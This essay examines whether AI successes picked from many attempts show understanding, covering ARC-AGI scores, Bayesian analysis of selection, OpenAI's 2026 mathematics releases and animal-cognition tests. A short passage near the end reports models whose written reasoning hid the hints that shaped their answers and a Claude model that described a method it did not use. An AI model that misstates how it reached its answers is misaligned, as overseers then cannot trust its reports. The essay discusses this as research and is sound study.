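Whether language models can do well on these puzzles is no longer in dispute. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. High scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 took longer, but according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the winning score in its competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed 85%.

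The systems that did this still combine several parts. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Separate copies of an open-source language model write and test programs, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score, which fits Chollet's prediction that a combination would succeed. ARC Prize has also become friendlier to repeated attempts. In 2024 it complained about systems that need 100 guesses, but a year later it wrote that "refinement is intelligence" (ARC Prize, 2025).

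ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, penalizes guessing more directly. Its small games have no stated rules or goals, and the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time. A system that tries every move will score badly even if it eventually wins. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. This is much closer to understanding than picking one of 8,000 programs, although the score does not count moves that a model considers and rejects before it acts.

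The question of credit has moved from the number of attempts to memory. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it kept only the notes it selected, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

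Differences in the software used to run the models can change which model looks best. With the standard software, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. Faisal reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.5% for Gemini 4 Argon with software that preserves their reasoning. Harding and Sharadin would favor the second comparison because they think each model should be tested under the conditions that suit it best. The standard software is fairer for comparing what models do with the same help.

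Some scores also come from selecting between whole runs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had Claude Opus 4.8 play every public game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, Claude Fable 5 played that game too, and they kept the higher score. They disclose this rule, so readers can allow for it. Without the disclosure, readers would see only the higher score and not know that another run had been discarded.

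## How strongly a selected success supports a claim of understanding

Zeng and colleagues kept the better of two runs on some games. This selection weakened the kept run as evidence about the model, though it did not make the run itself any worse. An assessor can use probability theory to measure how much evidence a selected success provides, and the answer depends mostly on how much they know about the failed attempts.

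### One success among many attempts

Suppose that a solver that understands a certain problem gets it right on half its attempts, and an ignorant solver gets it right on one attempt in 1,000. A perfect checker tests the answers. An assessor who does not know which kind of solver this is learns only that at least one of N independent attempts succeeded. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable this news is if the solver understands than if it is ignorant:

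Bayes factor = (1 − 0.5^N) / (1 − 0.999^N)

The assessor multiplies the earlier odds of understanding by this number. If the probability of understanding was 10% beforehand, the odds were 1 to 9, and a success on a single attempt raises them to 500 to 9, a probability of 98%.

| Attempts (N) | Solver that understands succeeds at least once | Ignorant solver succeeds at least once | Bayes factor | Probability of understanding, starting from 10% |
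|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 500 | 98% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 1.0% | 100 | 92% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 10.5 | 54% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 10% |

With 10,000 attempts, a solver that understands the problem and one that doesn't are both almost certain to succeed at least once, so a success is almost no evidence of understanding. Most of its value as evidence is already lost at 1,000 attempts, when the solver without understanding would succeed once on average.

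Suppose the assessor sees the whole record, and 500 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. Each success multiplies the Bayes factor by 500, and each failure roughly halves it, so the result is about 10^1199 in favor of understanding. If exactly one attempt had succeeded, the record would favor the ignorant solver by more than 10^297. Both records fit the description "solved it within 1,000 attempts", which on its own gives a Bayes factor of only 1.6. That description is weak evidence because it omits the number of successes, not because the solver made many attempts.

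Many searches stop at the first success, and knowing the number of that attempt is enough to calculate a new Bayes factor. With these success rates, a first success on the second attempt favors understanding by 250 to 1. A first success on the tenth attempt favors neither solver, and one on the twentieth favors the ignorant solver by about 1,000 to 1.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a solver that understands succeeds half the time. On a very hard problem, it might succeed only 1% of the time. A first success on the twentieth attempt would then favor understanding by about 8 to 1, instead of counting strongly against it. Selecting a success from 100 attempts would reduce the Bayes factor only from 10 to 6.7. An assessor therefore needs some idea of how often an expert would fail before treating a long run of failures as a sign of ignorance.

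The ignorant solver's success rate matters just as much. If it is a blind guesser whose chance of writing a valid proof is 1 in 2^200, a success within a million attempts still gives a Bayes factor of about 2^180 in favor of a solver that usually succeeds. But this is evidence only against blind guessing. A solver that applies standard methods without grasping why they work also lacks understanding, yet it would succeed much more often than a blind guesser, and nobody knows exactly how often.

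### A generator that has seen the answer

The calculation so far compares two hypotheses, but a third could explain the record equally well. The answer may have been in the generator's training data, and the generator may reproduce it on half its attempts.

Suppose an assessor initially assigns a probability of 10% to understanding, 10% to memory and 80% to ignorance. Seeing 500 successes in 1,000 attempts practically eliminates ignorance and leaves the other two at 50% each. Another million attempts at the same problem would not help distinguish understanding from memory, because both predict the same results.

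Memorisation is a less likely explanation for success on unsolved problems, since they should have no published solution. But Tao told Patel that when people set AI models to work on every open Erdős problem, the models sometimes found a solution already in the literature. A model can also remember a method without having seen the answer. Tao said that in most of the genuine successes, the AI had combined an obscure technique with some other known result. Combining them takes more than recall, but a model could do it without understanding why the technique works.

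### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question, which is whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact before anyone has observed it than from being built to fit a fact already known. They call the second case accommodation. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions mainly impress the uninformed, because the theory and the facts are the same either way. Others think prediction provides better support than accommodation.

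In 1988 the philosopher Patrick Maher gave an example that makes Mill's position hard to accept. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The 99 results agree with both lists, yet anyone would rather bet with the second person.

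Maher argues that the second person's success is evidence of a reliable way to predict the coin. A guesser would get all 99 tosses right only once in about 6 × 10^29 tries. Even someone who initially gave this person a one-in-a-billion chance of having such a method should now be convinced. The first person's list would have matched the 99 tosses however bad that person was at predicting coins.

In 2003 Roger White developed this idea into a general reply to people who think the order of theory and data can't matter. He argued that the order matters only because a successful prediction is evidence that the theorist was reliably aiming at the truth, since someone with poor aim would probably have missed. A theorist who already has the data will produce something that fits it whether their aim is good or bad, so the fit is no evidence about their aim.

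Selection can have the same effect as accommodation even if the generator never sees the data. A program that writes thousands of formulas at random and keeps one that fits ten measurements doesn't use the measurements to write the formulas, but with enough formulas a fit is almost guaranteed. In Greenblatt's work on the ARC puzzles, candidates had to agree with the examples to be selected. The test grid played no part in the selection, so only a correct answer there was a successful prediction.

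A success can still be very unlikely by chance even when it is selected from many candidates. If a million people each guessed 99 coin tosses, the chance that at least one of them would get all 99 right would be about 1 in 6 × 10^23. The effect of selection depends on how the number of candidates compares with the odds against each one.

White's account also shows why selection is less of a worry for a proof than for a scientific theory. We need to know whether a theory will agree with future observations, and the theorist's aim is evidence about that. A valid proof establishes its theorem however good or bad the solver's aim was, so the aim matters only for judging the solver.

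### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a stricter rule for evidence. She holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test is "severe", meaning that the claim would probably have failed it if the claim were false.

In the example above, an ignorant solver allowed one attempt fails 99.9% of the time, so the test is severe. With 100 attempts it fails 90% of the time, with 1,000 it fails 37% of the time, and with 10,000 it fails about once in 22,000 tests. A success after 10,000 attempts therefore gives almost no support to the claim that the solver is better than the ignorant one. Assessors can reach this judgment without estimating how probable understanding was beforehand, which helps when they disagree about that probability.

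Mayo developed the idea partly in response to researchers who run many tests in search of a significant result. A scientist who runs twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect where none exists. Some statisticians object that the evidence depends on the data, not on what the scientist might have done with other data. For a selected success, the two sides can mostly agree if they describe the data precisely. "The only attempt succeeded" and "at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded" are different pieces of evidence, and the Bayes factors of 500 and 1.6 already reflect this difference.

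A test can be severe for one claim and not for another. A solver that gets the right answer on 500 of 1,000 attempts has passed a very severe test of the claim that it does better than luck, but not of the claim that it understands, because a solver that had memorised the answer would have done equally well.

### The newsletter fraud

In a well-known swindle, someone writes to 1,024 people about a company's shares, telling half that the price will rise that week and the other half that it will fall. The next week, the swindler writes only to the 512 who received the correct forecast, and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, one reader has received ten correct forecasts in a row and may be willing to pay a lot for the eleventh. The swindler needed no knowledge or luck, because the method always produces one such reader.

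In the newsletter fraud, any particular reader had one chance in 1,024 of receiving ten correct forecasts, the same as if an honest person had made them by tossing a coin. A reader who receives ten correct forecasts therefore has evidence, with a Bayes factor of 1,024, for a forecaster who is always right. The reader's mistake is to forget how rare such forecasters are. If there are a million swindlers for every infallible forecaster, the odds are still almost 1,000 to 1 that the newsletter came from a swindler.

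Someone who hears about the newsletter only because an impressed reader is telling everyone about it is in a worse position. A fraud would have been certain to impress somebody, so the story is no evidence against fraud.

The same difference applies to an AI system that has made 1,000 attempts at a problem. If an assessor chooses the 300th attempt before seeing any results and it is correct, the Bayes factor is 500, despite the other 999 attempts. If the developer chooses which attempt to show, the Bayes factor is 1.6, even if it is the same answer.

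### Selecting among problems

Selection among attempts at one problem also happens in research mathematics. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), for some of the problems people picked the best of a few attempts, and OpenAI submitted that one.

A developer can also try many problems and publish only the ones it solves. Tao described this effect in the same interview in early 2026, saying that AI tools can work on a huge number of problems and "you just pick the winners". AI had by then helped to solve about 50 of some 1,100 Erdős problems, which looked amazing on social media, but in systematic studies a tool's success rate on any given problem was, he said, perhaps 1% or 2%.

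The 50 solved problems were also unusual in that almost all of them had practically no literature, because Erdős had posed them once or twice and few people had seriously tried to solve them. A problem may stay open for decades because it is neglected rather than because it is hard.

Unreported failures can make a solver's ability look much broader than it is. If a broad solver can solve half of all problems of a certain kind and a narrow one can solve 2%, then ten proofs from ten attempted problems favor the broad solver by about 95 trillion to one. But if it took 500 problems to get those ten proofs, the full record favors the narrow solver by about 10^129 to one. A reader who sees only the ten published proofs can't tell how many problems were tried.

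In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to work on without finding a solution. A month later, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor that the team had tried about 500 problems. If the rumor is true, the success rate was about 2%, in line with Tao's estimate.

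A checked proof found after many failures is not a lucky guess, because a blind guesser who tried 500 theorems would have practically no chance of proving any of them. If a mathematician attempts 500 problems and proves ten theorems, the 490 failures don't change the reasoning in those ten proofs. The failures are evidence about how the mathematician will do on the next problem. Tao expected that people who tried the tools on their own favorite problems would again see success rates of 1% or 2%.

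But selection among problems can matter when the rival explanation is a method more capable than blind guessing. Suppose a model that only recombines standard methods can solve one open problem in 1,000. If it tries 10,000, it will have about ten valid proofs to publish. To rule out recombination as the explanation for a published proof, readers need to know how many problems the model tried.

A fixed set of problems provides that number in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes its curated set of open problems as offering a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics. First Proof does the same on a smaller scale. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch right. Nobody could hide the failures, but ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, since six successes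 are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had given the model. The total was about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), which makes the success rate 9.3%. However, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 63% of the results are full solutions, while another 27% settle special cases. Counting only full solutions, the rate is about 6%.

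Both rates are far too high for a solver that succeeds once in 1,000 problems, which would have produced about four results. The release therefore gives much stronger evidence of a broad ability than ten selected proofs could, even though the model failed on about nine problems out of ten. The difference between the 9.3% and Tao's 1–2% doesn't show that models had become five or more times better, because the two sets of problems differ. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, but any such rate depends on which problems are counted.

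There was also little room for selection among finished attempts, because most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem used 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to Scientific American, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

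A model given one prompt can still try and reject a great many approaches before it answers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation behind a result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. But the model itself chooses which approaches to reject, so if it does so for good reasons, the selection is evidence of understanding rather than an alternative to it. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders mostly can't see what it rejected or why.

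The average also excludes the problems the model did not solve. If the model spent the same average time on each of those, the whole project took about 12,000 hours of such thinking, or 32 hours per result.

The model's best-known result, presented in a 199-page paper, is a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that this result did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, which they take to mean that it used far more than three hours of computation. A proof like this, which also has a version in the proof-checking language Lean, could not have come from blind luck. But without knowing the number of attempts, nobody can estimate how readily the model could produce another proof of this kind.

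OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof. Leech and colleagues count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics.

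Estimates of how many papers did have one vary:

- *About 45% of the papers*, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics.
- *300 main results from 719 manuscripts, or 42%*, in Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).
- *About a third of the results*, in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

Part of the difference probably comes from counting different things. Xena's 45% covers every paper with some Lean code, but the code does not always contain the main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not even state the main theorem. One paper proves a 1960 conjecture of Christer Lech in commutative algebra, but its code covers only a corollary. The corollary is also an impressive result, and its checked proof is no more likely to be luck because the code omits the main theorem. But an assessor should count only the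 corollary as verified by the checker.

Some kinds of result are also easier to reach by search than others. A counterexample can be a single object that a computer can test quickly, as with the Jacobian conjecture, so a search through many candidates may find one. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, for which testing one object after another would not have been enough.

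With only one attempt per problem, the success rate cannot show whether the model can solve about 9% of the problems almost every time and the rest never, or has a 9% chance on each of them. Either would be remarkable, but they would give different results if OpenAI ran the model again on the 372 problems it solved. The model would solve nearly all of them in the first case and about 35 in the second.

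The success rate also can't distinguish understanding from a good memory for methods. Mathematicians who know the methods provide better evidence. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick of replacing a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from another branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers that use it appear in the model's solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". Sauer calls both solutions deeply creative.

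The model evidently learned the trick from people rather than inventing it. But the published papers did not contain the solutions, and the model had to recognise that the same idea would help with two very different problems, which simple recall explains poorly. These are still only two solutions out of 372, and they were noticed because they surprised an expert.

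## Tests that separate understanding from successful search

Sauer could judge the model's solutions by reading them. Animals leave no written reasoning, so for more than a century psychologists have devised tests to distinguish an animal that understands a problem from one that keeps trying until something works.

### Cats, chimpanzees and pigeons

In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published experiments in which he shut cats in wooden cages that they could open by pulling a loop of string. Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*, describe how a cat would squeeze against the bars, bite and scratch until it happened to claw the loop. Escaping alone could not show whether the cats understood the string, but their escape times provided evidence. A cat that had suddenly grasped what the string did should have escaped quickly from then on. Instead,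 the times fell gradually over repeated trials as the cats dropped the useless actions. Thorndike concluded that they learned by trial and error.

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler replied that the cats could not have done better, because nothing they could see connected the string to the door. He gave chimpanzees problems in which everything relevant was visible. In the best-known one, a banana hung out of reach. Most of the chimpanzees kept reaching for it, but one named Sultan stopped, dragged some crates under it, stacked them and climbed up. Köhler called this insight, because the whole solution appeared at once.

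In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues got pigeons to behave much like Köhler's chimpanzees by training the parts of the behavior separately. The pigeons learned to push a box toward a green spot on the wall, to climb on a fixed box and peck a toy banana above it, and not to fly at the banana. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box was movable and there was no spot. The pigeons looked back and forth for a while, but within a couple of minutes they pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it. Epstein knew exactly what the pigeons had practiced, while Köhler did not know everything his chimpanzees had done before. The pigeons' success shows that a sudden solution does not have to come from insight into why it works.

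A replication by Luciano is more revealing, although it used only two pigeons. Luciano trained them to push the box *away* from the spot. In the test, one pushed the box away from the banana and the other did not push it. A bird that understood what the box was for would have had no reason to move it farther from the banana.

Rodrigues and colleagues moved the problem to a touchscreen, where they could count every step. Pigeons pecked to steer a Pac-Man figure around barriers to a banana, and learned separately to send it through portals to a green dot. Only three of the eight birds reached the test puzzles, which combined the two skills. On their first attempt at the first puzzle, these three took an average of 4.7 more steps than necessary. The pigeons did far better than chance, which the researchers estimated by simulating a figure that moved at random.

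A test on new cases needs more than one, even if the solver gets only one try at each. In one puzzle with unhelpful portals, two birds reached the banana without using them on the first attempt, while the third went through them 11 times before it stopped using them. On the next attempt, the third bird made no mistakes and the other two got stuck going through the portals repeatedly. Judging from the first attempt alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about all three.

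### Crows that could not see the result

Some crows and parrots can pull up meat on a hanging string within seconds of first seeing it. They pull, step on the slack to hold it, and pull again. Each successful pull brings the meat visibly closer, so a bird could solve the task by repeating whatever has just worked, without the insight that many researchers credited it with. The sight of the meat would then select among the bird's actions by rewarding partial progress, as the scoring does in Dawkins's weasel program.

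Taylor, Medina and colleagues (2010), in *An Investigation into the Cognition Behind Spontaneous String Pulling*, removed most of the visual feedback that could select successful actions. They tested 12 wild New Caledonian crows in three groups of four. Three of the four crows that began with an ordinary string got the meat on their first trial. The researchers then hung the string through a three-centimetre hole in a board, so that a crow could see the meat only from directly above. A crow that had imagined the whole process in advance should have done almost as well with the board as without it. Instead, the share of pulls that crows followed by stepping on the string fell from 96.5% to 55.7%, and they made ten times as many errors. They made errors in 63% of attempts when they had not looked down the hole first, compared with 9% when they had.

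Of the four crows given the board without any practice, one solved the problem, and that bird improved gradually. When a mirror gave another unpractised group a side view of the meat, two of the four solved it about as efficiently as the experienced birds. With groups of only four, the statistical test that Taylor and colleagues used can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if every bird gets worse, and they call for larger samples. But a later experiment supports their findings. Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016) report in *How Insightful Is ‘Insight’?* that performance also dropped sharply when researchers looped the strings so that the first pulls did not move the food.

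Neilands and colleagues looked for errors that would reveal how crows solve a different problem. Dropping a heavy block down a tube tripped a platform and released food, but a light block did nothing. Only two of 12 crows dropped blocks without being taught, and one of them soon stopped. The other won the food in ten trials, but it dropped 22 light blocks and only 12 heavy ones. A record of its successes alone would have looked like mastery of the task and hidden the fact that it was ignoring weight. After the researchers taught the other 11 crows to drop blocks, those birds chose the heavy one in 125 of 140 trials, which shows that the crows could tell the blocks apart.

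Crows may still be able to plan. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) used screens to hide each stage of a problem from the others. In one version, a crow had to use a stick to get a stone and then use the stone to release food, while ignoring a useless second stick. In the later trials, picking up a tool and merely inspecting an apparatus counted as a mistake, so the crow had to decide before it looked. Four of eight crows learned a harder version, which mixed three kinds of trial, in 25 to 69 trials. Three then had to keep track of the apparatuses instead of the tools in a new version. They chose correctly in 16 to 18 of the first 20 trials when they started with a stick, but none reached that standard within 20 trials when they started with a stone.

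In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) showed crows a baited apparatus, let them choose among five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The researchers conclude that the crows can plan for a specific future use of a tool. The same species can therefore depend on feedback for one problem and plan ahead for another, so we have to judge its understanding separately for each problem.

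### What each kind of test rules out

The animal experiments suggest four kinds of test, and a fifth needs a solver that can communicate.

- *New cases with few attempts* leave little room for search and none for a stored answer.
- *Predicting the effect of a change* requires more than having found something that works. Someone who opens a lock by trying every code can't say what a new notch would do.
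- *Saying which candidates will fail*, before any test, shows how much of the selecting the solver could do itself. If ten of 1,000 programs work and a model has to name the ten, guessing will find only one in every ten such tests, on average.
- *Errors* can reveal the rule behind a success. When the strings in Taylor and colleagues' study crossed and had different patterns, the crows chose the one attached to the meat only 32.5% of the time. This is worse than guessing, because they preferred the string that hung directly above the meat.
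- *Explaining so that others can go on* shows whether what the solver has grasped is useful beyond its own answer.

Researchers have used several of these tests on language models. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes a test of GPT-4 on addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 did better than chance but much worse than on ordinary sums. Researchers who checked the intermediate steps in multiplication found that models sometimes reached the right product through wrong calculations.

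Another experiment, like the board with the hole, removed information that the solver was supposed to need. Researchers scrambled the sentences of a common-sense test into nonsense, and the model RoBERTa still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It must have been using associations between words. These models are long obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out unfamiliar rules in few actions, are much better evidence of what models can now do with new cases.

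### Definitions without use

School exams are based on the assumption that someone who answers a few well-chosen questions correctly understands the whole concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake.

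An interpretation of a concept sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions a *keystone* if any interpretation a person could plausibly hold that gets the whole set right is also right everywhere else. If a machine misunderstands the concept in a way no person would, it can pass the keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

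"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing their own and editing others. In a separate test, models wrote an example of a concept and later judged whether it fit the concept. The table gives the failure rates. For classifying and self-judging, the rates are scaled so that 1 means no better than chance.

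| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing | Contradicting itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| All models tested | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The scaling makes the classification failures look worse than they were, since a scaled rate of 0.55 means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues also did not report people's scores on the same tasks. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. The rates all come from models that are now out of date, but the gap between defining and using a concept is still worth testing for.

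DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, yet it misused concepts about as often as the other models, so consistency does not guarantee understanding. GPT-4o, by contrast, did contradict itself. It explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. If it had written twenty versions and kept one that it judged to rhyme, the failure might well have gone unnoticed. A test for potemkin understanding should therefore cover answers both before and after selection.

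### Random questions and graded levels

Testing more of a subject makes such gaps easier to find. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) define a subject as a large set of questions, with a probability for each question and a score from 0 to 1 for each answer. An agent understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer (one that scores 0). It may sometimes say "I don't know". This definition concerns only behavior, so Block's conversation machine could pass.

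The rule about ridiculous answers is expensive to check. For an agent to have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, it can give one at most about once in 2,000 questions. To be 95% confident that the agent meets this limit, a tester needs to ask about 5,800 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham recommend 10,000 questions as a rule of thumb, which would cost $100,000 if people assessed the answers at $10 each.

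Explanations can reduce this number. If half the questions are about multiplication and the agent gives a correct procedure for multiplying, the tester can concentrate on the other half. This assumes that the agent uses the procedure and would apply it every time, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that both assumptions are optimistic. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives reason to doubt them. When hints in the questions influenced DeepSeek-R1's answers, its written reasoning did not acknowledge them about a quarter of the time. A tester should therefore check a stated procedure on new questions before giving credit for the other questions it is supposed to cover.

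Leyton-Brown and Shoham also suggest that a single success could sometimes be enough to show understanding. If someone solved the P versus NP problem, the most famous open question in theoretical computer science, nobody would ask for more evidence that they understood the theory of computing. That is reasonable for a person. In Mancoridis and colleagues' terms, such a proof is a keystone for people, but it may not be one for a machine, which might find the proof by a long search and still give ridiculous answers to a first-year student's questions.

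Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, grade understanding instead of setting one pass mark. One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which divides the larger by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until nothing remains. They distinguish five levels:

1. Finding the answer for an easy pair, such as 24 and 15.
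2. Showing every step for a harder pair, such as 462 and 948.
3. Writing a program that works for any pair.
4. Finding an example with a given property, such as the number below 55 that takes the most steps when paired with 55, or explaining the algorithm to someone who struggles with division.
5. Working out the effect of a change, or explaining why consecutive Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before) take the most steps.

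Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could reach the first three levels. They tried the scale on 23 students, whose scores fell steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest. Doctoral students clearly beat undergraduates only at the top two levels, which suggests that those levels measure something deeper than the ability to follow the steps. GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students overall, although that result is now dated.

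Reid and Vempala asked students and GPT models for a network on which an algorithm for finding the maximum flow between two points would use exactly six paths. Six of the nine students drew six separate routes side by side, and the other three did not try. The six probably saw, without running the algorithm, that this design would work. Every GPT-generated network that the researchers reviewed was too small to need six paths. When asked about a true statement, GPT-4 and GPT-4o sometimes offered a counterexample, found that it failed, and then offered another instead of concluding that none would work.

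Barman and colleagues (2024), collaborators of De Regt, proposed a similar but broader benchmark that would question people and machines about scientific phenomena at three levels: recalling information, combining it into an explanation, and inferring what would happen if circumstances were different. Someone who had memorised a textbook might do well on recall and familiar explanations, so most of the evidence of understanding would come from the third level.

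### Whether the solver can pass its understanding on

The physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an AI system has scientific understanding if it can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context, and can also transfer its understanding to a human expert. The first condition is close to de Regt's criterion. In their test, a student learns a theory from a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, and a referee then questions both. The teacher passes if the referee can't distinguish the quality of the student's explanations from that of the teacher's.

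A computer-checked proof need not come with such an explanation. Chuma and colleagues describe results that are "verified but rootless": anyone can confirm them, but nobody has the feel for them needed to extend or teach them. For Chuma and colleagues, following a proof means being able to change a step and see what happens, or to apply the approach to another problem. A proof can be checkable line by line without allowing this. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry produced one geometry solution with more than a hundred steps, many of which the system's developers call extremely tedious for a human reader. Grant Sanderson, who makes videos explaining mathematics, wrote that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". When people had to check proofs themselves, they gained some understanding along the way, whereas a proof checker confirms the result without giving anyone that understanding.

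A proof that readers can't follow shows a lack of understanding in the readers, but not necessarily in the solver. Chuma and colleagues traced the academic ancestry of 64 winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, and found that 47 of the lines run through Leibniz and only four through Newton. Newton trained few successors, but nobody concludes that he didn't understand calculus. Similarly, William Thurston's papers on foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, gave only the key points. Many mathematicians struggled to follow the proofs, and people left the field, but Thurston evidently understood his own theorem. An unexplained proof is therefore weak evidence that its solver lacks understanding, especially if nobody has asked for an explanation. A solver's inability to answer questions about its proof is much stronger evidence.

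Even a good explanation may not show how a model found its answer. Chuma and colleagues cite research by Anthropic on how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. The model used one process to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When asked, it described the carrying method taught in school. A child could learn addition from that explanation, so the model might pass a transfer test despite describing a method it had not used.

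Readers may also supply most of the explanation themselves. Tao and others developed much of the explanation of the Jacobian counterexample after it was public, so people's better understanding of it now is not evidence that Fable understood it. To measure the solver's contribution, researchers could give one group of mathematicians only the proof and let a second group question the solver as well. Both groups would then attempt related problems without the solver's help. If the second group did better, the solver had probably taught them something. The test needs new problems because people can complete a task with help without learning from it. In a study that Chuma and colleagues cite, developers who learned a new programming library with AI assistance scored about 17% lower on a test of their understanding than those who learned it without AI.

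### Whether search can pass the tests

In principle, search can pass any of these tests. For example, a solver can answer Reid and Vempala's question about the number below 55 by trying all 54 numbers and counting the divisions each one takes. The answer is 34, which takes eight. Gruber and colleagues interpret even the crows' planning as mental trial and error. If they are right, the crows used mental search to pass a test designed to exclude a different kind of search.

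Testers usually limit the number of attempts and withhold the selector. The feedback a guesser gets matters much more than the number of attempts. Suppose a tester asks for 20 yes-or-no predictions about how a system will respond to changes. A guesser who submits one list has about one chance in a million of getting everything right. With 1,000 different lists, and only a pass or fail for each whole list, the chance is still about one in 1,000. But if the tester marks each prediction separately, the guesser can correct the wrong ones and submit a perfect second list.

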